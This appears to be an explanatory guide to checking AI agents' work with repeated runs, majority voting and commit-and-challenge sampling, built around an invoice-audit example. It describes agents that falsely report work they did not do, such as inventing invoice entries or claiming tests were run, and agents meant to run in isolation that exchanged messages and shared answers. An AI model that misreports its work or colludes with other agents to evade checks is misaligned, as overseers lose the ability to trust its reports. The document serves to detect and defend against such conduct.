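# Repeated runs and challenges: how to catch AI agents that err or cheat

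## What repeated runs and challenges can catch

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a database. People who delegate work to an agent often see only the result, and reading it closely is a weak check because a column of figures looks the same whether the agent calculated them or made them up. They can check it better by running the task several times and comparing the outcomes, or by demanding evidence that the agent could not easily produce without doing the work. Both techniques are decades older than AI agents. Engineers developed the first for unreliable circuits, and theoretical computer scientists developed the second for using a weak computer to check the answers of a powerful, untrusted one.

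Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 supplier invoices, the matching contracts and a copy of its payments ledger, and asks which invoices it overpaid. The agent returns a list of 37 invoices with an amount for each, and reports that it checked all 1,000 against the contracts. The person or program that must then decide whether to write to the suppliers is the verifier. If the company gives the same task to the agent again, or to other agents, each of these runs is a replica. Replicas may use the same model or different ones.

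### Kinds of fault

Suppose the agent loses its place in a long table and skips invoice 412. A fresh run would probably not skip the same one, so this is a random error. Now suppose the contracts grant a discount for payment within 30 days but leave unclear whether the count starts at the invoice date or at delivery. Every run of the same model may settle on the same wrong reading. This is a shared fault, a mistake that several replicas make because they have something in common. Replicas built on different models can also share a fault. If their copy of the ledger lacks last month's refunds, they will all be wrong about the same invoices.

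A replica is dishonest if its report doesn't match what it did or found. For example, it might open 200 of 1,000 invoices, make up plausible entries for the other 800, and report that it checked them all. Similarly, agents in documented cases have claimed to run tests that they never ran. This definition doesn't depend on intentions, so a verifier can apply it without deciding whether a model has them.

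In distributed computing, the study of many computers working on one job, Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, calls a component faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. A fail-stop component halts in a way that the others can detect. A Byzantine one may do anything, including colluding with other faulty components, so the class covers both dishonest replicas and honest blunders. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) splits the class for groups of language models into agents that follow the protocol but answer wrongly and agents that act as adversaries, and assumes that the remaining agents cannot tell which is which. The verifier of the invoice list is in the same position, because an invented entry and a careless one can be the same wrong number.

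### Two questions that often get mixed up

A company that buys an agent's work from an outside provider may want to know whether the provider ran the model it declared. It also wants to know whether the agent's report is true, which is a separate question. A provider might charge for a large model and secretly use a small one that still finds every overpaid invoice. The large model, run exactly as promised, might misread the discount clause a thousand times.

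The two questions need different evidence. Re-execution means running the same computation again from the same inputs to see whether it gives the reported output. A match supports the provider's statement about the model, but the rerun misreads the clause in the same way. Looking up invoice 412 in the ledger tests the report but doesn't show which model wrote it. The agent's remark that it checked all 1,000 invoices also belongs to the second question, since a report can be false about the work as well as the result.

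Conventional machines have a similar gap. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease designed methods for several processors to agree on a reading from a device such as a radar. They warned that a faulty radar may supply meaningless values, and that their methods guarantee only that all the processors use the same value.

### The two techniques in their simplest form

In repetition, the verifier gives the same instructions and files to two or more replicas, keeps them from seeing one another's work, compares the results, and accepts or rejects them. For the invoices, the useful comparison is line by line. If the second run flags 35 invoices, 33 of which were among the first run's 37, then six are in dispute, four flagged only by the first run and two only by the second. An accountant can read those six contracts in an afternoon. The comparison gives no reason to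 recheck the 33 invoices that both runs flagged or the 961 that both passed, so any mistake the two runs share goes undetected.

A challenge has more steps: commit, challenge, respond, check. Along with its list, the agent hands over a commitment, a short code that fixes a record so nobody can change it unnoticed. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes completely if one character of the input changes. The agent could supply 1,000 hashes, one for each invoice's working entry (the clause applied, the amount due, the amount paid). The verifier waits until it has the hashes, then draws ten invoice numbers at random and asks for those entries. The agent sends them, and the verifier checks each entry against its hash and the documents.

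The order of the steps matters because an agent that learned the ten numbers beforehand could do those ten honestly and invent the rest. If the agent has already invented 200 of the 1,000 entries, it escapes detection about 11% of the time with ten random draws and about 0.1% with thirty, provided that the verifier can recognise an invented entry. Unlike repetition, a challenge can catch an agent that ran only once. The last step is the weakest, because an entry that the verifier cannot check against anything outside the agent's own record proves only that the agent wrote it down in time.

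### Where the techniques come from

Repetition with a vote goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), which proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority's result as true. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed triple-modular redundancy, which uses three identical modules and a voting circuit. Identical copies protect against hardware failure but not against a mistake in the program, since every copy runs the same program. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis therefore introduced N-version programming in 1977, in which separate teams write their own programs from one specification and a further component compares the outputs. They conjectured that independent effort would make identical faults much rarer, but later experiments found that the versions did not fail independently.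 Challenges come from the interactive proof, described by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They compared an ordinary proof to one written in a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where the listener may interrupt.

Their first example shows how an unpredictable question can expose a false claim. A prover with unlimited computing power asserts that a number x is not a square in arithmetic modulo m (where only remainders after division by m count). The verifier cannot work this out alone. It picks a random number r and tosses a coin, then sends the prover r² on heads or x times r² on tails and asks which way the coin fell. If the assertion is true, only the heads message is a square, so the prover can name the toss every time. If the assertion is false,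 both messages are random squares and the prover can only guess. A false claim survives one toss with probability 1/2 and twenty tosses with probability below one in a million. The verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin and needs to know nothing about the prover. Hiding the choice of question until after the claim applies the same idea to invoices, though questions about invoices seldom have such clean mathematics behind them.

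### How many runs are enough

The number of replicas needed depends on what the verifier wants from them and on who compares their outputs. In the table, f is the largest number of faulty replicas the arrangement must withstand.

| Aim | Replicas | If f = 1 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | f + 1 | 2 | At least one replica is sound; the faulty ones do not all match it |
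| Outvote the faulty replicas | 2f + 1 | 3 | A trusted voter sees every output; sound replicas give the same output |
| Let the replicas agree among themselves | 3f + 1 | 4 | No trusted voter, unsigned messages, reliable delivery |
| Settle a dispute by refereeing | f + 1 | 2 | At least one replica is honest; a referee can check a small step of the work |

Two runs can reveal a fault but not which run is faulty, so a third is needed to give a majority. A component called the voter compares the outputs and picks one, or reports that there is none to pick. With 2f + 1 replicas, at most f of them faulty, at least f + 1 are right, so the voter can find the correct answer by counting. Schneider proves this for Byzantine failures, so it holds even if the faulty replicas conspire to give the same wrong answer. This matters for a yes-or-no verdict on an invoice, because any two wrong verdicts are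 identical. Amounts are easier to check, because unrelated mistakes usually yield different sums. If replicas fail only by stopping, f + 1 are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

That row assumes a *trusted* voter, which is a strong assumption. If three independent runs each get a verdict wrong 5% of the time, a perfect voter reduces the error rate to about 0.7%. A voter that itself fails 1% of the time leaves an error rate of about 1.7%, mostly from its own errors. Von Neumann found that in a machine that votes at stage after stage, a voter that fails one time in six or more lets errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. A program that compares invoice numbers will fail far less often than that, but a language model judging whether two long reports agree might not.

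The other condition is harder to meet with AI agents. Schneider's replicas are deterministic. They start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, so they produce the same output unless something is broken. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two sound runs can differ in wording, rounding and the order of the list. Because of this variation, and because the number of compromised agents can change over time, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents. That seems too sweeping for the invoice case. The theory requires only the sound components to be predictable, and a verifier who asks for a yes or no on each invoice removes much of the harmless variation. Sound runs can still disagree on hard cases, so the voter can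 no longer treat a minority verdict on those cases as a sign of a fault.

The 3f + 1 count applies to a different arrangement, one with no central party. For example, one agent might read the ledger and tell two others how much a supplier owes. One of them stops the next payment and the other writes the claim letter, so they must act on the same figure. Lamport and colleagues describe this problem as a story about a commander and his lieutenants, some of whom are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

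With three generals, a single traitor defeats any method. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first must attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor instead. He sends "attack" to the first lieutenant and "retreat" to the second, who truthfully tells the first what he heard. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which case he is in and attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

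A fourth general breaks the tie. Each lieutenant relays the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true copies against one false. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay truthfully, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. Because three generals cannot cope with one traitor, larger groups have limits too. For example, six generals cannot cope with two traitors. If they could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing two of the six parts, since the traitor would control only two parts.

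The extra replicas are needed because a faulty member can send different messages to different recipients. A trusted voter prevents this by being the only recipient. Signatures expose it. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the two lieutenants can compare their orders, find the commander's signature on both "attack" and "retreat", and know that the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages let the loyal generals agree however many traitors there are. With a trusted voter, 2f + 1 replicas are sufficient against f wrong votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which applies majority voting to language-model runs, instead justifies using 2f + 1 replicas rather than 3f + 1 on the grounds that model errors are not malicious and may count as crashes. That reason fails because a mistaken replica still returns a vote, while a crashed one returns nothing.

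Experiments in which language models must reach agreement have produced conflicting results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents exchanged messages to settle on a number in which none of them had a stake, and a single Byzantine agent made consensus collapse. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) used networks of seven agents, for which the classical limit is two traitors, and reported that on school mathematics problems most network layouts kept consensus with as many as six malicious members. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and ignore bad advice, but it has no way to check an arbitrary number. Neither result changes the theorem, which guarantees agreement against the worst possible traitors, not just those built for an experiment. Invoices fall between the two tasks, because an agent can check a colleague's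 figure only if it has access to the contract.

Refereeing needs only one honest replica, and the verifier doesn't have to know which one it is. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Feige and colleagues on a weak verifier facing two or more competing provers, and notes that later researchers extended it to arbitrary computations. A referee with little computing power can settle a dispute by checking one small step, so the honest replica doesn't need to win a vote.

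All of these counts depend on f, which the verifier has to assume. Schneider can keep f small because he assumes that each failure affects at most one processor, which is reasonable when the processors have separate hardware and power. He needs replicas to fail independently, meaning that one replica's failure on a task does not change the probability that another fails on it. Five runs of one model on one copy of the ledger are not separated in this way, so a single ambiguous clause can raise f from zero to five. The voter then receives a unanimous wrong result, and no dispute arises for a referee to settle.

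## Choosing replicas that fail differently, and keeping them apart

How often replicas make the same mistake depends partly on the task, which the verifier can seldom change. But the verifier can influence it before the first run by choosing the models, instructions and data, and by deciding what the replicas can see of one another.

### What replicas can have in common

Two runs of one model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Two models from one developer have different weights but probably learned from overlapping data by similar methods. Even competing developers train their models on much of the same public text. The verifier usually makes replicas more alike by giving them the same prompt, and with it the same specification, the statement of what counts as a right answer. If they all open the contracts with a tool that drops the last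 row of every table, they all miss that row. They also share any gaps in the data, such as last month's missing refunds.

The ways of making a second replica differ in how much of this they remove.

| What the verifier changes | Mistakes this can separate | What the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh run of the same model) | Slips that depend on the model's random choice of words | Weights, instructions, tools, data |
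| The wording of the task or the order of the files | Slips that a phrase, an example or a position in the list sets off | Weights, the meaning of the instructions, tools, data |
| The model | Quirks of one set of weights, and some of one developer's training | Much training text, instructions, tools, data |
| The method or the data source | Faults of one tool, one procedure or one file | The question, and the weights if the model stays the same |
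| The worker (a person does the task) | Mistakes peculiar to language models | The question, the documents, and whatever is hard for everybody |

Rewording the instructions can help less than expected, because both versions may omit the same detail. "List the invoices we overpaid" and "find payments above the contract price" look different, but neither specifies when the 30 days for the discount begin. To make the specifications independent, a second author has to write instructions from what the company wants, without seeing the first author's text.

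Using different methods can further reduce the overlap between the runs' errors. One run might check the invoices one at a time, while another writes a program that adds up what the company owed each supplier over the year and compares the totals with the bank statements. If refunds are missing from the ledger, the bank statements will show them. Both runs must still interpret the discount clause, as must an accountant who does the job by hand.

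### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

N-version programming relied on the hope that people who work separately make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

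Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference version that had already gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

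Even if the programs failed independently, some failures would coincide by chance. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, gives a recalculated figure of 127 expected coincidences, based on each program's failure rate. The actual count was about ten times as high, roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation. Two of these faults show how competent people can make the same mistake. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one of the points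 was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. With the straight-line mistake, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. A verifier who compared outputs would have noticed most of the cosine failures but missed all 37 joint straight-line failures, unless the two wrong outputs differed.

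Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove individual slips more readily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

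Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. In the original paper, they acknowledged that they had tested only one small program and that 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless.

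Testing can reveal that programs' failures are dependent, but it cannot rule out dependence when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli make this point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion runs. Nobody can run enough tests to check that.

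### The same specification, given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They spread 23 models across five harnesses (a harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and runs it step by step) and asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. This made 69 configurations, with one attempt each. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs.

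On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 admitted programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently.

That ratio of 3.7 shouldn't be compared directly with the tenfold excess of 1986, because one bad program raises the expected number for the whole pool. A program that fails 10,469 times will often fail together with others by chance. Within single languages the excess is much larger. About three joint failures would be expected among the 13 Pascal programs if they failed independently, but Ron and colleagues counted 419. They found the same number among the Rust programs and among the Python programs.

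The repeated number comes largely from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the faulty programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle, and for a flat triangle they can be very different. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 around the midpoint of the long side encloses all three, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

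Random inputs seldom expose the difference. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million escapes detection in 200 random tests about 92% of the time, so the acceptance screen was unlikely to catch it.

Changing the harness or the language didn't remove the mistake. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs from different harnesses, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same harness. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages, 81 did. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A verifier who chose Codex would have needed no second version, but the acceptance test would not have shown that in advance.

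The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems wrong for the circumcircle, since the condition clearly states that the points must fit inside a circle. A better example of a weak specification is a pair of conditions about angles, which programmers could implement with either the angle itself or 360 degrees minus the angle. The two versions agree in exact arithmetic but not under the tolerance that the specification prescribes for comparing numbers, and programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed on these conditions. A clearer specification would fix the angle problem but would probably do little for agents that use the wrong circle.

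Writing several specifications helps only if their authors are independent too. In an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, one person wrote all the specifications in three different specification languages, so Knight and Leveson note that only the syntax was independent.

### What voting in threes gained

Ron and colleagues next formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

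The fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program inflated the mean for single programs. That program failed 10,469 times, which, averaged over 48 programs, accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, the mean of the other 47 would be about 173, much closer to what the triples achieved. A longer acceptance test would have had a similar effect for less money, since a program that fails once in a hundred inputs rarely survives 500 tests.

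No triple failed more than 419 times. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any triple with at least two of those 18 would have a faulty majority on all 419. There are 5,406 such triples, or 31% of all triples, and if only they failed, the mean number of failures per triple would be 130.96, almost exactly the published mean. The worst program's other mistakes are outvoted because hardly any other program shares them.

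Voting even made the shared mistake slightly less frequent, because the programs that made it were in the minority. They were 37.5% of the pool but formed a majority in only 31% of the triples. If they had been more than half of the pool, voting would have produced the mistake more often than picking one program at random.

A verifier can catch more errors than the vote by investigating every disagreement. On this pattern, 31% of triples return the wrong majority answer on the 419 inputs, but all three programs are wrong in only about 5% of triples. In the rest of the failing triples, one program gives the right answer and disagrees with the other two. This is a reason to read the contract whenever the verdict on an invoice is two to one.

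### How often language models make the same mistake

One specification and one geometrical mistake don't show how alike models are in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, by counting how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Counting only the questions both models get wrong matters because two good models agree most of the time by being right.

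On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% of the time. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford University, the rate for 71 models was 60%, against one third by chance. These chance rates are somewhat too low, because a good test question contains at least one tempting wrong answer. Some of the agreement would then be due to the questions rather than the models, but it is equally bad for a verifier.

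Kim and colleagues then examined what makes two models more likely to agree on their errors. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average ones. Choosing better models therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but other good models are more likely to share those that remain.

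Models with different names may still be the same model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The study tested models that are now old, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. But if errors converge as accuracy rises, newer models should share at least as many errors, and later measurements suggest that they do.

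Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing developers, were right on 91 to 93% of 400 response pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The estimate is rough because each model made only about 30 mistakes, but the lower end of its 95% interval is still 0.42.

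When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, and the Gemini models had 0.40 with one another. Using different providers therefore did not lower the correlation on this task. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered it to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A vote among all 11 models was 91.5% accurate, while the three strong models alone reached 93.3%.

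Simpler changes did little to make judges' errors differ in the same study. Among the small models, judges that used the same style of prompt were no more alike in their errors than judges that used different styles. When two copies of one model differed only in the random seed used in training (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices), their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

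Adding a different model seems to help more than running the same one again. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples of a single model, but 0.42 between six different models of similar quality. Three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The models must be similar in quality for this to work. Chen also tested every group of three from 15 models of mixed quality on a harder test. On average, the group's vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member, because the two weaker models outvoted the stronger one.

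Sometimes every model gets the same question wrong. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 answered the same 17 problems (5.2%) incorrectly. A few of the 17 may be grading errors, because automatic grading can misread an answer. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that no model got right. Models can sometimes guess the right option, so studies that rely on multiple choice probably understate how often all models would fail on a task like the invoices, where no options are given.

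How the verifier draws repeated runs also matters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with Chen's 0.80, because fresh seeds only make the randomness in each run independent. If the model misreads a clause nine times out of ten, most runs will still misread it.

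Results from other tasks vary, and the measures differ too much for a ranking, but all of them show overlap between developers:

- On everyday calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.65 between the right and wrong answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less like the others, mostly at 0.38 to 0.54.
- On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).
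- On questions of Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

Developer and price are thus poor guides to how differently two models fail, but a verifier can compare how the models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with file compression in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the answers have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts this way, after correcting for how often each character occurred. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Beyond the number expected by chance, the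 least similar pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs.

Comparing the *meaning* of the answers didn't separate the pairs in this way. The compression measure is only a rough guide, because it correlated weakly with shared errors (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning) and the models had no tools. For agents, Tieman and Markou recommend comparing whole configurations, including the instructions, memory, tools and history. A more direct test is to give the candidates 50 old invoices whose correct treatment the company already knows, and count how often they get the same invoice wrong.

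People's errors may be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, compared with its own 0.74 to 0.82 for models. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is approximate, and people also share misconceptions, as the students of 1986 did. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* recommends mixing models with human review and rule-based checks. The evidence supports this more than adding a sixth model to five. For the invoices, a rule-based check might be a short program that applies the discount terms to every line, once somebody has decided what those terms mean.

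### Keeping the runs apart

Choosing replicas that fail differently doesn't help if one can read another's answer. If the second run copies the first, the two provide only one piece of evidence, however different their models are. An agent can copy without bad intent. If it finds a spreadsheet called "overpayments_final" in its working folder, it will reasonably open it.

Results usually leak between runs through ordinary conveniences. Many agent products keep a memory, which is a set of notes carried over between sessions, so the second run may start with the first run's conclusions. If a verifier asks for a second attempt in the same conversation, the agent can see the first answer and is reviewing it, which may be useful but isn't an independent run. Shared folders, ticket systems and comment fields in the ledger can also pass on results.

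Caches cause two problems. A response cache stores the answer to a prompt and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, so the second run never takes place. The verifier may notice that the two reports are identical and that the second arrived immediately. A cache of intermediate results is harder to spot. If the first run misreads a 3% discount as 8% when converting the scanned contracts to text, and later runs reuse that text, every run will work from 8% even though none copied another run's answer.

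Telling agents to work alone is a weak way to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Separate preliminary findings from 2026, on the website collusion.wiki, describe about 18,000 posts, most of them on a public wiki, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to their tasks.

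Most verifiers run a handful of agents for an afternoon and face nothing on that scale, but they should still enforce separation through access rights and check afterwards whether it held. The computer that hosts a run can log which files the agent opened and which addresses it contacted, so the verifier need not rely on the agent's own account. The verifier can also put a different reference number in each run's copy of the files. If run A's report contains run B's number, information has leaked between the runs. Not finding another run's number proves little, because an agent could pass on an answer without it.

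Knight and Leveson's 1986 procedure is still a good model. They told the students not to discuss the project and took questions by email, so that nobody could pick up a hint in conversation. When a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. They allowed any reference books because two separate companies might consult the same ones. A verifier can treat agents similarly by letting every run use the same public sources, sending any clarification of the task to all of them, and keeping each run's notes and results private until every run has finished.

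Isolated runs must each repeat work that the others have already done. If converting 1,000 scanned contracts to text takes a lot of work, the verifier can do it once, check a sample against the originals and give the text to every run. All the runs then depend on the same conversion, but the verifier knows this and has checked its quality. Agents can also discuss their answers, as long as each has submitted its own result first.

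### A checklist for choosing and separating replicas

1. **List what could make every run wrong at once.** Typical causes are an unclear clause, a missing month of data or a faulty file reader. Fix these before paying for more runs.
2. **Test the candidates on old tasks with known answers.** Drop the weak ones, because in a vote they can defeat a better model.
3. **Count joint errors in the same test.** Among candidates of similar quality, prefer those that are seldom wrong on the same items.
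4. **Use more than one model if the budget allows.** Choose different developers and find out whether the products run on the same underlying model. Expect some shared errors anyway.
5. **Make repeated runs of one model as different as is cheap.** Give each a new random seed, its own examples and a different order of files.
6. **Have a second person write the instructions** if the meaning of the task is open to dispute.
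7. **Change the method or the data source for at least one run,** for example by starting from the bank statements instead of the ledger.
8. **Give a human reviewer the documents before the agents' answers.** If time is short, start with the disputed items and the clauses on which many items depend.
9. **Start each run in an empty workspace.** Switch off memory and response caching, remove earlier results, and restrict each run's access to what the task needs.
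10. **Keep the host's logs and look for leaks before counting votes.** If one run saw another's answer, count the two as one.

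## Running the replicas and comparing what they did

Repeating a calculation uses only computing time, but repeating an agent's actions has consequences. If the company asks three replicas to pay invoice 412, the supplier may receive three payments. If it asks them to claim back an overpayment, the supplier may receive three letters, perhaps naming three different amounts. The verifier wants to compare what several replicas would do, but have only one action carried out.

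### Several opinions, one payment

The verifier can give each run a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment where the agent can act without affecting the original. Each run changes its own copy of the ledger, and the verifier compares the copies afterwards. The copies should all come from the same snapshot, because if a refund arrives between the first copy and the second, two sound runs will end with different ledgers. The company can copy its ledger but not its bank, so the sandbox also needs a program that simulates the bank. If the simulation accepts every payment, the verifier can't see how the runs would handle a refusal.

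Another option is to let the replicas propose actions but not carry them out. Each replica can read the ledger but not change it, and returns its proposal in a fixed form, such as "pay, invoice 412, €1,020". The voter compares the proposals, and a separate program, the only one with access to the bank account, carries out the agreed one. That program should first check that the invoice is still unpaid, since somebody may have paid it in the meantime. Proposals work less well when each step depends on the response to the previous one. For example, a supplier's website may issue a reference number that the agent has to enter on the next page. The replicas then have to vote on each action, and all of them need to receive the same response.

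Even a single program can pay twice. If the connection drops before the bank replies, the program can't tell whether the bank received the request, so it may send the request again. An idempotency key prevents a second payment. The key is a unique code that the program attaches to the request and reuses whenever it retries. The bank keeps a list of codes, and if one arrives again, it returns the original result instead of making another payment.

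*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect of an action, which is the change on the server, from the response the agent receives. The two can differ in several ways. A request may time out even though the payment went through. A change may not show up at once, because some databases take time to copy it to all their servers. A server may do only part of the job, such as creating a record without the amount, and still report success. Another process may change an invoice after the agent last read it, so that a request that looked valid fails.

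Their remedy is a layer of code between the agent and its tools. After an unclear response, this code checks the server's state to see whether the action took effect. It repeats the request, with the same key, only if the action did not take effect. If the outcome is still unclear, it waits and checks again.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated runs, half of them with the extra code. One of the two tasks was to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, 76% of the runs without the code produced duplicate writes, compared with 20% of the runs with it. Yet 96% of the runs without the code met the task's definition of success, so a verifier who checked only whether the invoice was in the records would have missed most of the duplicates. The comparison probably overstates the code's benefit, because the prompt for the runs without it told the agent to retry without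 checking and to leave out the keys. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that checked and retried, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

Their key would not work for replicas without a change. It is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. This suits one agent that repeats its own request, but three replicas would produce three different keys, and the bank would pay three times. The key has to come from the task, for example "payment of invoice 412", so that every run produces the same one. The bank would then act on the first request it received, so if one replica asks for €1,200 and the other two ask for €1,020, it may pay €1,200. The key prevents repeated payments but doesn't select the right one, so the replicas have to vote before a request goes to the bank.

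### When two outputs count as the same

Before a voter can count votes, it needs a rule for deciding which outputs match. The rule can produce a false match, which hides a disagreement by treating different answers as the same. It can also produce a false mismatch by treating equivalent answers as different, which wastes the accountant's time and can split the votes for the right answer.

Comparing the text exactly takes little compute and works well for invoice numbers and yes-or-no verdicts, but it reports a false mismatch between "€1,250.00" and "1250 EUR". The usual remedy is to normalise the values first by converting amounts to cents, writing dates in one format and sorting lists. But normalising can also cause a false match. If two runs both give a payment date as 03/04/2026, but one means 3 April and the other means 4 March, a program that reads every date with the day first will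 treat them as the same. Specifying the format in the instructions is safer than guessing it afterwards.

If the voter allows small differences between numbers, whether it finds a majority may depend on which answer it checks first. For example, if amounts match when they differ by no more than a cent, then €100.00 matches €100.01, and €100.01 matches €100.02, but €100.00 doesn't match €100.02. Rounding to whole euros gives consistent groups, but it separates €100.49 from €100.51.

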